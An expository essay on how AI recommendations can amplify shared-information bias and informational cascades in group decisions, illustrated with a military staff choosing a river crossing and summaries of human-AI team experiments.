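An experiment with real groups suggests the same. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006), Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues gave 135 three-person groups a personnel case with four options. Groups whose members all initially favoured the same wrong option hardly ever found the best one. Groups whose members disagreed did better, even when nobody initially favoured the best option. The 1985 groups split between two wrong candidates had done no better than the others, perhaps because the students were working from memory and remembered too few facts to settle a disagreement.

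### How the biases reinforce one another

Brodbeck and colleagues combined these findings in the information asymmetries model. The model starts with who knows what, because how a group handles its facts decides the outcome only when they form a hidden profile. Its central prediction is that a group can do better than a vote of its members only if there is a hidden profile and the group treats all its facts evenly.

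The model includes three ways that groups treat facts unevenly. A group has a negotiation focus when its members trade opinions instead of facts. It has a discussion bias when they mention and repeat some facts more often because everybody knows them or because they support somebody's favourite option. It has an evaluation bias when they give those facts more weight.

These problems make one another worse. Members who trade opinions agree sooner, so they stop while they are still mentioning shared facts, as in the first row of the table of rounds above. Members are also less likely to mention a fact they think is weak, so bias in their private judgment also biases what the group hears. Juries differ in how soon they turn to opinions. Brodbeck and colleagues cite a study by Hastie, Penrod and Pennington in which about a third of juries voted early and often, and another third went through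 the evidence before choosing a verdict.

The biases can be useful. Going over shared facts helps people from different specialties understand one another, and sticking with a favourite saves time when a decision is urgent. But even when a group votes for the right option, Greitemeyer and colleagues note, members may need what they could have learned from one another if the group has trouble carrying out its decision. A staff that has rightly chosen the ford will still want its operations officer to know that another unit's trucks are going to clog the bridge road, because the brigade would need that road if it couldn't use the ford.

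The model is more useful as an overview of the problem than as a tested theory. Brodbeck and colleagues said that nobody had investigated many of the links between the biases, including whether focusing on negotiating opinions makes people judge the facts more one-sidedly. Rothmund and colleagues' result four years later suggests that it does, since students who learned that others agreed with them became more biased. *How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) gives a simpler version, in which success depends on how intensively and evenly a group discusses and thinks about its facts.

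### Poor memory or an early preference?

Lightle and colleagues doubt that groups handle information as badly as this research implies. They argue that the structure of a hidden profile turns ordinary forgetfulness into wrong decisions. In their second experiment, groups filling in their checklists corrected 124 of the students' 141 mistakes about shared facts (88%), but they could not do the same for unique facts. Since the shared facts favour the wrong candidate, correcting mistakes about them strengthens his case, while the errors in the case for the best candidate remain.

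Lightle and colleagues call this the group correction factor. They calculated that if groups had corrected mistakes about unique facts at the same rate, their success rate would have risen from 35% to 67%. Biased memory mattered much less. Students correctly remembered 76% of the bad points of their favourite candidate and 85% of the facts overall, and removing that difference would have raised the success rate to at most about 40%.

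This also provides an innocent explanation for some of the time groups spend on shared facts. Two people who remember the same fact differently have a discrepancy to sort out, but when someone mentions a fact nobody else has seen, the others have nothing to compare it with and the conversation moves on.

The memory explanation and the preference explanation come from very different tasks. Lightle and colleagues gave students a label and a price for every fact, so a preference could distort little. All the groups that kept their information sheets succeeded, although nearly all their members had initially favoured a wrong candidate. Faulmüller and colleagues' students had to judge for themselves how much each fact mattered. They could study all the lists for as long as they liked, so poor memory cannot explain why naming a favourite early still cut their success rate by more than half.

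A staff has notes but no payoff formula, so it is much more like the students Faulmüller and colleagues studied. For such a group, the evidence best supports prediscussion preferences as the main cause. Members form these preferences mostly from shared facts, and the preferences then affect what they mention, how closely they listen and how much weight they give to what they hear. Forgetting probably matters more when officers speak without notes, for instance when a commander calls them together at short notice.

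The evidence that sampling is the main cause is weaker than the formula's simplicity suggests. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, concluded that groups fail because they mention too few facts overall, rather than because they favour shared ones. Greitemeyer and colleagues had group members take turns arguing for each option. These groups mentioned more shared and more unique facts than groups that talked freely, but their decisions were no better. Faulmüller and colleagues suspect that the members' early preferences were the reason.

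The discussion still matters a great deal. Faulmüller and colleagues calculated that groups whose members all knew every fact would succeed 58% of the time if one correct member could persuade the rest. Their real groups succeeded 7% of the time. If the majority decides instead, the calculated figure is 16%, and early preferences explain nearly all of the failure. The true share of failure explained by early preferences lies somewhere between these two estimates, and it probably depends on how willing a group is to listen to a lone dissenter.

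Most of the experiments on preferences also have Schulz-Hardt as an author and had students choose between invented job candidates. But Faulmüller and colleagues cite face-to-face studies by other researchers in which members discounted facts that went against their preferences. They also cite a finding that people who see themselves as competing with one another are slower to give up a first choice. Staff sections may also be slower to change their minds if they compete for the commander's attention or for the same trucks.

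## How one AI recommendation becomes shared information

Suppose the three officers at the river ask an AI to compare the two crossings, and all of them read its answer before they meet. The answer gives them facts, a recommendation and a frame, meaning the options, criteria and questions from which their discussion will start. Each contributes to a different cause of shared-information bias, and a staff can get one without the others. For example, the 101st Airborne officers who used a model to extract tasks and deadlines from an order got facts, and perhaps a little of a frame, but no recommendation.

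### Facts, a recommendation and a frame

Every fact in the AI's summary becomes one that all three officers know. By the earlier arithmetic, a fact that only one of them knew before would then come up 66% of the time instead of 30%. The officers have also just read the summary, so each of them is probably more likely to remember its facts. If reading it doubled each officer's chance of raising a fact from 30% to 60%, which is a guess, somebody would raise each of its facts 94% of the time. A fact that only one officer knew and the summary left out would still come up 30% of the time. The effect can also help the staff, because a summary that included the fuel depot would make the depot more likely to come up.

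A mistake in the summary may be harder to catch than a memory error. The groups that Lightle and colleagues studied corrected most of their mistakes about shared facts because members remembered those facts differently and could compare their recollections. Officers who have all read the same wrong sentence have no such differences to alert them to the mistake.

*Private Noise and Public Error in Collective Information Acquisition* (Salahshour, Bhargava and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 600 people, in groups of four, estimated the temperature of a room 25 times, using a thermometer display and one another's previous estimates. In some groups, the researchers added a small random error to each estimate separately for every reader. In others, they added an error from the same range before posting the estimate, so several people could read the same wrong number. Groups with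 posted errors spent more rounds closely agreeing on a wrong temperature, although they did not follow one another any more closely than the other groups did. Their errors reached several people at once and so were less likely to cancel out. By the same logic, three officers who misread a map will probably make different mistakes, but if an AI summary has the wrong depth for a ford, all three receive the same mistake.

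In Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt's experiments, participants who knew the others' preferences paid less attention to the facts that followed. An AI's recommendation might have the same effect before the meeting has begun. It also agrees with any officer who already leans towards the bridge, and that kind of agreement made the students Rothmund and colleagues studied slow to correct a mistake.

In *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which people took turns judging whether a news story was true. Most participants saw both an AI's verdict and the judgments of those before them. The AI's verdict carried about as much weight as 3.5 earlier human judgments when people had formed their own impression first, and about as much as six when they saw the verdict first. The participants were strangers judging news, and a staff officer may trust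 a colleague more than they trusted one another.

The frame changes which subjects come up at all. Stasser and Titus observed that group discussion is often "thematic and consensus confirming", meaning that groups stay on a few issues and strengthen whatever agreement is emerging. An AI's comparison of the crossings can determine those issues in advance. If its table has rows for distance, load, cover and rehearsals, the logistics officer has to open a new subject to mention the fuel depot. A table with a row for each section's field would leave a visible gap where fuel should be. This path has the least direct evidence of the three, because Stasser and Titus offered the remark as background to their model and did not test it.

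A staff can lose both unique facts and objections along these paths. A unique fact, such as the depot, tends to go unmentioned because only one person knows it and nobody asks. An objection is a reason to doubt the favoured option, and it need not depend on unique information. All three officers know that a neighbouring brigade is close enough to help at the bridge, but the fires officer may suspect that it will be busy elsewhere by then. Objections tend to go unmentioned because the person who has one compares it with the AI's answer and with colleagues' silence, and decides that it is probably mistaken, so an officer can report the depot and still not mention a doubt about the bridge.

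### What the AI has read

The AI can make the river problem harder or easier, depending on its files. We assume that it weighs all facts equally, as the officers do. We use "shared file" to mean the order, the briefings and the map display that everybody has seen.

| What the AI has read | Facts for the ford (A) | Facts for the bridge (B) | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared file | 1 | 4 | B |
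| The shared file and one section's running estimate | 3 | 4 | B |
| The shared file and two sections' estimates | 5 | 4 | A |
| The shared file and all three estimates | 7 | 4 | A |

If the AI sees only the shared file, its case for the bridge is more one-sided than any officer's. Each officer would have arrived with four facts for the bridge and three for the ford, a balance that two new facts could overturn. Instead, each finds a clear recommendation based on a count of four to one, which deepens the hidden profile. If the AI sees all three estimates, it recommends the ford and can list the six facts that were each known to only one officer, so the profile is no longer hidden.

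The AI still gives the wrong answer when it has read only one section's estimate, which may be the most common arrangement in practice. Suppose each officer privately gives the AI the shared file and their own section's estimate. The AI recommends the bridge to the intelligence, logistics and fires officers, each time by four facts to three. When they meet, they find that three separate consultations all favoured the bridge, although each left out four of the six facts that should decide the matter. The officers can therefore share an AI recommendation without anyone circulating it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), a paper on forecasting with AI, describes this as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single source that is always available and sounds authoritative.

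The facts the AI lacks will often be the unique ones. A secret report that the enemy has moved a tank company could not go into the Pentagon's ChatGPT service, which is for unclassified work. Even when a report is not secret, somebody has to load it before the AI can use it. If the AI's data is a day behind the intelligence section's, it has roughly the same information as the rest of the staff.

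Even if the AI has read everything, its recommendation still has to persuade the officers. All three arrived preferring the bridge, and each can vouch for only two of the six new facts, so they may look harder for faults in the case for the ford than they did in the case for the bridge. If the AI lists the facts behind its recommendation, they can check each one with the section that supplied it. If it answers only "ford", they learn which option it recommends but none of the facts that support it.

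### Counting the same evidence twice

An AI that has read only the shared file gives the officers no new facts, but they may take its agreement for a second opinion. The logistics officer starts with three facts for the ford and four for the bridge. The AI's recommendation rests on one fact for the ford and four for the bridge, all of which he already has. If he counts them again as separate evidence, his totals become four for the ford and eight for the bridge. He now needs five new facts to lean towards the ford, up from two. His two colleagues hold only four that he lacks, so even if everybody shared everything, he would count eight facts on each side. Without the AI's answer, he would have counted seven for the ford and four for the bridge.

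Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models it using overlap, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already holds. When the AI has read only the shared file, its overlap with each officer is 100%, and the officer should give its recommendation zero weight. When it has read everything, each officer already knows seven of its 11 facts, an overlap of 64%. But the AI then has all of the officer's evidence, so the officer should adopt its count. Few officers would know which case applied unless somebody told them what the AI had read.

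In Kong and colleagues' model, if people ignore overlap and trust the AI fully, a more capable AI can make them less accurate once they already have more than half of its evidence, because they count more evidence twice. Some distrust can protect them, since giving the AI too little weight partly offsets the double counting. Training officers to trust the AI more could therefore make their judgments less accurate when the AI reads the same files they do.

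A stronger AI would not necessarily solve this. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, an earlier paper from the same group, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) showed that when an AI draws more and more evidence from a fixed pool, the average overlap between its evidence and a given person's hardly changes. To lower the overlap, the staff has to give the AI documents that the officers have not read. Amin and colleagues also found that when overlap is low, even people who double-count shared evidence do better with an AI's advice than without it. When overlap is moderate, a weak AI harms them and a strong one helps. When overlap is high, the decision should go to the person alone or, if the AI is good enough, to the AI alone.

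Professionals make the mistake of treating an AI's prediction as independent of their own judgment when both rest on the same information. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), 227 radiologists each diagnosed patients from chest X-rays, both with and without predictions from an AI that was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, improved diagnoses, but seeing the predictions did not improve them on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray. The predictions helped when the AI was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain. Each radiologist worked alone, so the experiment does not show whether a group would have noticed the overlap.

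### Five officers and an AI that is right 80% of the time

Double counting distorts how officers weigh facts, but an AI's answer can also lead officers to withhold objections when nobody makes a mistake. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) described how this can happen in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. An informational cascade occurs when a person who has seen what others chose does best to follow them, whatever the person's own information suggests. One of their examples is a journal referee who learns that other journals have rejected a paper. The referee reasonably leans towards rejecting it too, and the next referee then hears of one more rejection.

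In a hypothetical example, a staff has to choose between two courses of action that are equally likely to be the better one. The AI picks the better one 80% of the time. Each of five officers, judging from their own information, would pick it 70% of the time, and one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. The officers first read the AI's answer, then form their own views and vote without discussion.

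An officer who agrees with the AI has nothing to decide. For an officer who disagrees, there are two possibilities:

- The AI is right and the officer is wrong: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.
- The AI is wrong and the officer is right: 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14.

When the officer and the AI disagree, the AI is right 0.24 / 0.38 = 63% of the time, so the officer does better to vote with it. The same reasoning applies to the other four officers, so the vote is unanimous and the staff is right 80% of the time. No one learns that any officer had doubts.

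Without the AI, each officer would vote for their own view, and the majority would be right whenever three, four or five of them were:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 83.7%

So the staff does worse with the AI than without it, even though the AI is better than any of the officers.

The staff could do better still by counting all six views and giving each the weight it deserves. The AI's answer is worth odds of 4 to 1 (0.8 against 0.2), and each officer's view is worth 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1. Officers on opposite sides cancel out. If three oppose the AI and two support it, one opposing view is left over, and 2.33 is less than 4, so the staff should keep the AI's answer. If four oppose it and one supports it, three are left over, and 2.33³ is 12.7, so the staff should override it. Four or more officers oppose a correct AI only 3.1% of the time, and they oppose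 a wrong one 52.8% of the time. The staff is then right in two kinds of case:

- The AI is right and at most three officers oppose it: 0.8 × 0.969 = 0.775.
- The AI is wrong and at least four officers oppose it: 0.2 × 0.528 = 0.106.

| How the staff decides | How often it is right |
|---|---|
| Every officer sees the AI's answer and votes for what is most likely right | 80.0% |
| The officers vote without an AI | 83.7% |
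| The staff counts all six views and overrides the AI if at least four officers oppose it | 88.1% |

The officers hold enough information to correct about half of the AI's errors, but it does not show in their votes. Suppose two of them compare notes and find that both privately disagree with the AI. The chance that the AI is wrong and both officers are right is 0.2 × 0.7² = 0.098, and the chance that it is right and both are wrong is 0.8 × 0.3² = 0.072. Given both opinions, the AI is more likely wrong than right, so the two officers would be right to object, even though each was right to defer to the AI when they knew only their own opinion.

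*Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), compares people who see one another's information with people who see only one another's choices. Visible information accumulates until people far enough down the line almost always choose correctly, whereas learning soon stops if only the choices are visible. An officer who votes with the AI but adds "on my own figures it was the ford" keeps that information available to the rest of the staff.

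A commander could also mistake five identical votes for independent judgments and put the odds that they are right at 2.33⁵, or 69 to 1, a probability of 98.6%. The true probability is 80%, because all five votes repeat the AI's answer. Lu and colleagues show that this false confidence grows with each person who agrees, although the evidence stays the same.

### Where the silence begins and ends

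An AI has this effect only if it is more accurate than a single officer. If the AI is right 65% of the time and each officer 70%, the chance that the AI is right and a given officer is wrong is 0.65 × 0.3 = 0.195, and the chance of the reverse is 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245. Any officer who disagrees with the AI should therefore vote against it, so everyone still votes on their own judgment. The majority is right 83.7% of the time, as it would be without an AI. The AI doesn't improve this result because a majority of even one officer outweighs it.

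Raising the AI's accuracy from 69% to 71%, across the threshold, would lower the staff's accuracy from 83.7% to 71%, because every officer would switch from voting independently to following the AI. Bikhchandani and colleagues noticed the same effect with human leaders, where people later in a queue are better off if the first person is slightly less accurate than they are rather than slightly more accurate.

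Below the threshold, the order of speaking still matters. If the officers announce their choices one after another and the first agrees with the 65% AI, the others have two reasons to favour its answer, which together outweigh any one private view, so they all follow. If the first two oppose the AI, the rest follow them. If the first opposes it and the second agrees with it, their views cancel out, and the third officer is in the same position as the first. Five officers who spoke in turn would be right 78.9% of the time with the weak AI and 81.9% without it (assuming that an officer whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own view). So an AI too weak to override the private views of officers who vote at the same moment can still make them less accurate if they speak in turn.

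Bikhchandani and colleagues also argue that cascades are fragile because they rest on so little information. If five officers agree because of one AI answer, their agreement lasts only until someone has better evidence. A fresh photograph of mines on the bridge road would be much stronger evidence than odds of 4 to 1, and the officer who had it should speak up and would probably win the argument. Cascades suppress moderate doubts, those with a 60% or 70% chance of being right, and these are probably most of what a staff has to go on when it plans.

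These sums assume that people calculate perfectly. Kawamura and Vlaseros (2017), in *Expert Information and Majority Decisions*, tested real people. Committee members voted on which of two boxes held a prize. Each had a private hint that was right 65% of the time, and in some committees everyone also saw the same public hint, which was right 70% of the time. They voted without talking for 60 rounds and learned the answer after each. In committees of 15, the majority followed the public hint in every round and was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 82.8% in committees without the public hint. In committees of seven, the difference was not significant, partly because members without a public hint often voted against their private hints.

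The public hint in this experiment was only slightly better than a private one. By Kawamura and Vlaseros's formula, always following the public hint would have been best only if it were right more than 92% of the time in a committee of seven, or more than 99% in a committee of 15. Yet members whose private hint disagreed with the public one voted with their own only about a third of the time, when they should nearly always have done so. Most underestimated how accurate 15 weak hints are when combined. Those who understood this mostly expected the others not to, and so had no way to change the result. Members voted with their own hint more often, about 60% of the time, when the researchers mentioned the 70% odds once at the start instead of showing a public hint on the screen each round.

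The same formula gives the best result five officers could get by consulting the 80% AI and voting silently. Each officer who disagreed with the AI would vote against it about 83% of the time, and the staff would be right 84.8% of the time, barely better than with no AI. To reach 88.1%, the staff needs to know what each officer thought before the AI's answer influenced them.

People in the news experiment gave the AI less weight than Kawamura and Vlaseros's subjects gave the public hint. The AI was right 75% of the time and people's unaided impressions were right barely more often than chance, so by the cascade arithmetic everyone should have followed the AI. Lu and colleagues found that the average person gave it only half the weight of their own impression. About a fifth gave the AI at least as much weight as their own view, so a chain that happened to start with one of them could follow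 the AI from the beginning. A staff may have the same mixture, in which case it matters a good deal who speaks first.

### When following the AI costs little

The case for following the AI becomes much stronger as its accuracy rises. The next table keeps the five officers' accuracy at 70% and raises the AI's.

| Accuracy of the AI, and of a staff that always follows it | Accuracy if the staff uses all six views in the best way | Cost of always following |
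|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85.9% | 10.9 points |
| 80% | 88.1% | 8.1 points |
| 90% | 92.5% | 2.5 points |
| 95% | 95.6% | 0.6 points |
| 99% | 99.0% | none |

If the AI is right more than 83.7% of the time, following it is more accurate than a vote without it. Above 98.6%, five officers should defer to it even if they all disagree with it. Lu and colleagues modelled a long line of people judging in turn and found that the AI should lead above 84.5%, if each person alone is right 70% of the time. They also found that trusting a weak AI too much leaves people worse off than having no AI, whereas trusting a strong one too little only wastes its information.

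People can lose a lot of accuracy by giving good AI advice too little weight. Kong and colleagues examined a test in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with the help of GPT-4o or a small Llama model. The help raised their accuracy by 21 points, but they gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight they should have, and GPT-4o alone did better than the people using it. GPT-4o is now an old model, so the gap on questions like these has probably widened. In that setting, a procedure that urged people to keep their own opinions would have made them less accurate.

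A staff choosing a river crossing doesn't know which row of the table applies. Multiple-choice questions have answer keys, but a headquarters seldom finds out whether the plan it rejected would have worked better. Nobody can therefore tell an AI that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 95% of the time. An AI's score on general tests is also a poor guide to how often it is right when it has not seen the fires officer's estimate.

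### What the sums take for granted

Unlike the officers in the cascade example, real officers talk before they decide. In the experiment reported in *Why Do Committees Work?*, members with private hints sent each other a simple message before voting. They decided significantly better than theory predicted, mostly because they told the truth and expected others to. This gives some reason to think officers would report their doubts if asked. But those committees had no hierarchy, and the abstract mentions no expert hint that members would have contradicted by telling the truth.

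The sums also assume independent errors, and that assumption matters most. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), majority voting works well only if members are better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated. People's errors often are correlated, with or without an AI. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, collective accuracy in every condition, including the one without AI, was lower than it would have been with independent errors. An AI does not always increase the correlation. In the same study, participants who had AI help on the first 15 cases and then worked alone shared fewer errors on the later cases than those who had never had it.

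Officers who read the same order as the AI will tend to be wrong more often when the AI is wrong. Suppose that each officer is still right 70% of the time overall, but 75% of the time when the AI is right and only 50% when it is wrong. Following the AI alone still gives the right answer 80% of the time. Combining all six views in the best way now gives it 82.5% of the time instead of 88.1%, so most of the benefit of hearing the officers' opinions is lost.

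The river crossing is the extreme case. If the AI has read only the shared file, it recommends the bridge, which all three officers already privately prefer. Nobody has an objection to suppress, and a secret ballot held before anyone saw the AI's answer would be three to nothing for the wrong crossing. Only the six facts in the sections' own estimates could change the decision.

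## Experiments with groups that consult an AI

The river example and the five officers show how an AI's answer could affect a staff if people behaved as the calculations assume. Experiments with real groups are fewer and messier. In the most useful one, researchers added a chatbot to a hidden-profile task and filmed the discussions.

### A chatbot on the selection committee

Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members*, had 215 students play an airline's selection committee and choose a long-haul pilot from four candidates. The best candidate, Gamma, had seven good points and three bad ones. Each of the other three had four good and six bad. The researchers split these 40 facts across three information sheets. All three sheets included the rivals' good points, Gamma's bad points and one of Gamma's good points, 16 facts in total. Each of the other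 24 facts appeared on only one sheet. Each sheet therefore showed three good and three bad points for Gamma, and four good and two bad for each rival.

Twenty-five teams had three people, each with one sheet, and no AI. Another 28 teams had three people and a chatbot called Alex, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and had all 40 facts. The last 28 teams had two people, and Alex had only the third sheet. That made Alex as badly informed as any single member, and it recommended one of the wrong candidates. The researchers told the teams that Alex had relevant information, but not how much.

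The students had ten minutes to memorise their sheets and then privately named a favourite candidate. They then talked face to face for up to half an hour, with the chat open on a laptop. They knew that one candidate was the best and that each of them had some facts the others lacked. Each would earn an extra three euros if the team chose that candidate.

| | No AI | AI with all 40 facts | AI with one sheet |
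|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 25 | 28 | 28 |
| Chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Shared facts that came up | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Unique facts that came up | 39% | 79% | 58% |
| Accepted the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |

(The last row covers only 24 and 22 teams, which is how 79% could accept the right advice when 68% chose the right candidate.)

Guessing would have been right 25% of the time, so only the fully informed AI helped. The members' early favourites explain much of the difference. Six of the seven successful teams without an AI, and all eight successful teams with the one-sheet AI, had a member who already preferred Gamma. In teams with the fully informed AI, having such a member made no significant difference. The University of Mannheim's *AI as a Team Member*, a plain-language account of the experiment, attributes this to Alex repeatedly recommending the candidate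 the members had most rejected, which made them look again at facts they had passed over.

The AI's recommendation probably influenced the teams less than the facts behind it. Of the 28 teams with the fully informed AI, 22 had it list all its information, and 18 of those chose Gamma. Only one of the other six teams did. The teams decided what to ask, so the more thorough ones may have done better anyway. Still, a staff that only asks an AI which crossing it recommends may miss most of the information the AI could provide.

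### Whether the chatbot crowded out people's own facts

More unique facts came up in both conditions with an AI, so the chatbot seemed to have the opposite effect. But members of the teams with the fully informed AI could read one another's facts off the screen, so the 79% doesn't measure what they would have volunteered.

The teams with the one-sheet AI are more informative. Eight of the 24 unique facts were on Alex's sheet and 16 were on the two people's. If a team mentioned all eight of Alex's facts, and the people mentioned their own at the 39% rate of the teams without an AI, the total would be (8 + 0.39 × 16) / 24, or 59%. The teams actually mentioned 58%. This estimate is rough, and if a team skipped some of Alex's facts, its members must have mentioned more of their own. But it suggests that people shared about as much of what only they knew as they would have without the chatbot.

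Once Alex's facts were mentioned, teams discussed them nearly three times as intensively as the unique facts on one member's sheet and nearly twice as intensively as those on the other's, though the second difference was significant in only one of two tests. Discussion also became busier overall, so the extra attention to Alex's facts did not necessarily reduce attention to the members' facts. On a measure of bias where 50% means that shared and unique facts were mentioned equally, these teams and teams without an AI both scored about 60%, while teams with the fully informed AI scored 51%.

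Much of this attention was suspicion. Compared with teams whose AI knew everything, teams with the one-sheet AI asked it for a recommendation about three times as often, questioned its answers more than twice as often, made it repeat its information more, and trusted it less. Zercher and colleagues explain this by social validation. Members could usually confirm what the fully informed Alex said, since every fact was on somebody's sheet, but nobody could confirm a fact that only Alex had.

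The suspicion protected these teams from a wrong recommendation, which fewer than half accepted, but it also kept them from the right answer. Anyone who added Alex's eight facts to their own sheet would have counted five good and three bad points for Gamma, and four of each for the others. In 22 of these 28 teams, Alex listed its facts on the laptop, so the team could see the evidence against its recommendation, but only five of the 22 chose Gamma. This looks like the failure that Faulmüller and colleagues found in people who had named a favourite early and then read every fact.

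For a staff, the closest match to the one-sheet Alex is an AI that has read the shared file and one section's running estimate. Zercher and colleagues' result suggests that such an AI will get more facts mentioned without improving the decision, and that officers will not simply obey it. The prediction about obedience is less certain. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, and the students said they saw Alex more as a tool than as a teammate, so officers may defer more to a current model. Alex would also often have disagreed with a member, because there were three wrong candidates that looked equally good. In the river case there are only two options, and an AI that has read the shared file agrees with everyone on the staff.

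The students also consulted Alex in the middle of the discussion, after they had privately chosen a favourite. A staff that reads an AI's course of action the evening before a meeting sees it before the discussion starts, and perhaps before its members have formed their own preferences.

### Hearing from the AI before or after the group has talked

Natali, Marconi and colleagues, in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, compared the two orders directly. Forty-six master's students in Milan worked on 19 logic puzzles. Twenty-two of the students worked alone with an AI, and the other 24 worked in groups of four. The AI was a mock-up with scripted answers and explanations, and 13 of its answers were right and six were wrong. The first nine were all right, so that people would come to trust it before it made mistakes.

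Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. The AI-first groups then saw the AI's answer and had two minutes to discuss it and decide. The group-first groups talked for one minute and gave an answer, then saw the AI's answer and had one more minute to give a final one.

| | Members' private answers combined | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI-first groups | 58% | 79% |
| Group-first groups | 50% | 75% |
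| Individuals with the AI | – | 69% |
| AI alone | – | 68% |

The gap between 79% and 75% is about three puzzles in 76, and the researchers could not show that either kind of group reliably beat the AI alone. The paper reports six groups, but its answer counts fit seven (three AI-first and four group-first). Six or seven groups are too few to show which order is more accurate.

The kinds of mistake differed more. Natali and colleagues looked at overreliance, where the first answer was right but the AI's answer and the final answer were wrong, and at unjustified rejection, where the first answer was wrong and the group rejected the AI's correct advice. Groups that talked first showed less overreliance and more unjustified rejection, as one would expect if talking first commits a group to its own answer.

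The comparison is not quite fair, though, because "first answer" means the answer agreed after discussion for the group-first groups and the members' private answers averaged by confidence for the AI-first groups. The group-first groups also had only half as long to think about the AI's advice, and Natali and colleagues suspect that this was one reason they disregarded it. A staff could avoid that problem by leaving more time for the second discussion.

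Natali and colleagues describe talking with peers as the strongest boost to performance, but in their group-first groups, talk alone removed fewer errors than the AI's advice combined with more talk. Combining the members' private answers gave 38 wrong answers. One minute of talk cut these to 32, and the AI's advice with another minute of talk cut them to 19.

Everyone in this experiment saw the same puzzles, so no member held unique facts that the group could overlook. The results bear on whether a group keeps a correct objection to an AI, but the puzzles had provable answers, which makes keeping one fairly easy.

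Two experiments by Yan and Gurkan did divide the information teams needed among their members. In *It Depends on the Timing* (2023), online teams developed a new product while a chatbot supplied critical facts in either the first or the second half of the task. The teams that got these facts early made better decisions. In Gurkan and Yan's *Early Chatbot Assistance Can Enhance Team Decision-Making by Promoting Cognitive Diversity*, teams with early help also shared more varied information and did more to combine it. These results are the best evidence against the worry that using an AI at the start of a meeting will cut discussion short.

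That chatbot gave facts, but an AI can also recommend an answer. *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, describes two laboratory experiments on teams making predictions. Early advice again led to better decisions, because teams adopted it more readily, but it also reduced their efforts to work out together what drove the outcome they were predicting. An early answer may therefore shorten the discussion that early facts would start, though this is only a guess, because the tasks in these experiments were very different from the one in the chatbot study. A shortened discussion would matter to a staff mainly after the plan was approved, when the officers had to adapt it without having thought through why it should work.

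### A risk score as tiebreaker

The best-known comparison of groups with individuals is an earlier study with a less encouraging result. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) recruited 326 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. For each case, the workers saw a short profile and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program that several American states have used. COMPAS was right on 57% of the cases in the pool. Ninety-three people decided alone, and the others formed 92 groups of two or three, who talked in a chatroom until they agreed.

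| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed with it when it was wrong | 53% | 68% |
| Disagreed with it when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Correct predictions | 55% | 58% |
| Confidence after correctly overruling the AI (out of 5) | 3.8 | 4.1 |

Groups followed the AI more often than individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled out, so groups and individuals did not differ significantly in accuracy. Groups that overruled a wrong prediction were more confident than individuals who did so. Individuals lost confidence whenever they departed from the AI, but groups did not. Working in a group seems to make it easier to maintain an objection once the group has adopted it.

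The chat logs suggest how the AI influenced the groups. Many discussions opened with its prediction, usually with a member saying whether they agreed with it. Members also cited the prediction to support their existing views. When they could not agree, some settled the matter by accepting the AI's prediction. In those cases, somebody had objected but dropped the objection because the group had to decide and the AI offered a neutral way to do so. A divided staff facing a deadline might well do the same, and the record would show a unanimous recommendation.

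The interface encouraged people to begin with the AI's prediction, because an automatic first message in every chatroom repeated it. Chiang and colleagues also counted any agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance. They did not ask people for their own view of a case before showing them the AI's prediction, so some of the 68% may have been groups that would have made the same mistake without the AI.

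Natali and colleagues found instead that groups were less prone to overreliance than individuals. The tasks probably explain the difference. One member can prove the answer to a logic puzzle, but nobody can prove that a stranger will commit another crime, so a group making that prediction has more use for the AI as a tiebreaker. Choosing a course of action is much more like predicting reoffending. However, Chiang and colleagues' groups were strangers with no expertise, and a fires officer has better reasons than they had to stick to a dissenting view.

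Groups whose members thought differently about the cases relied on the AI less but were no more accurate. The same researchers later tested a language model as a devil's advocate in such groups, where it argued against the favoured answer instead of supplying one.

### Votes that grow alike

A group can lose some of what its members know even when nobody feels pressure to conform. In *Will Humans-in-the-Loop Become Borgs*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study people who each received an AI's advice and decided separately. The advice made individuals more accurate, but it also made their choices more alike and reduced their "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI doesn't. In simulations based on the experimental data, crowds with AI advice did far worse than crowds without it.

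A fact that all three officers know and the AI lacks would count as unique human knowledge but not as unique information. The crowds also did not discuss anything, so the experiments cannot show whether discussion would have recovered the lost knowledge. They do support the earlier calculation, in which five officers with an AI that was 80% accurate were less accurate than five without one.

Fügener and colleagues also found that personalising the advice, so that not everyone received the same help, was a remedy for both individuals and crowds. The example of the five officers, each right 70% of the time, shows why this can work. If only some of them see the answer from the AI, which is right 80% of the time, before they vote, those officers will vote with it and the others will vote on their own information.

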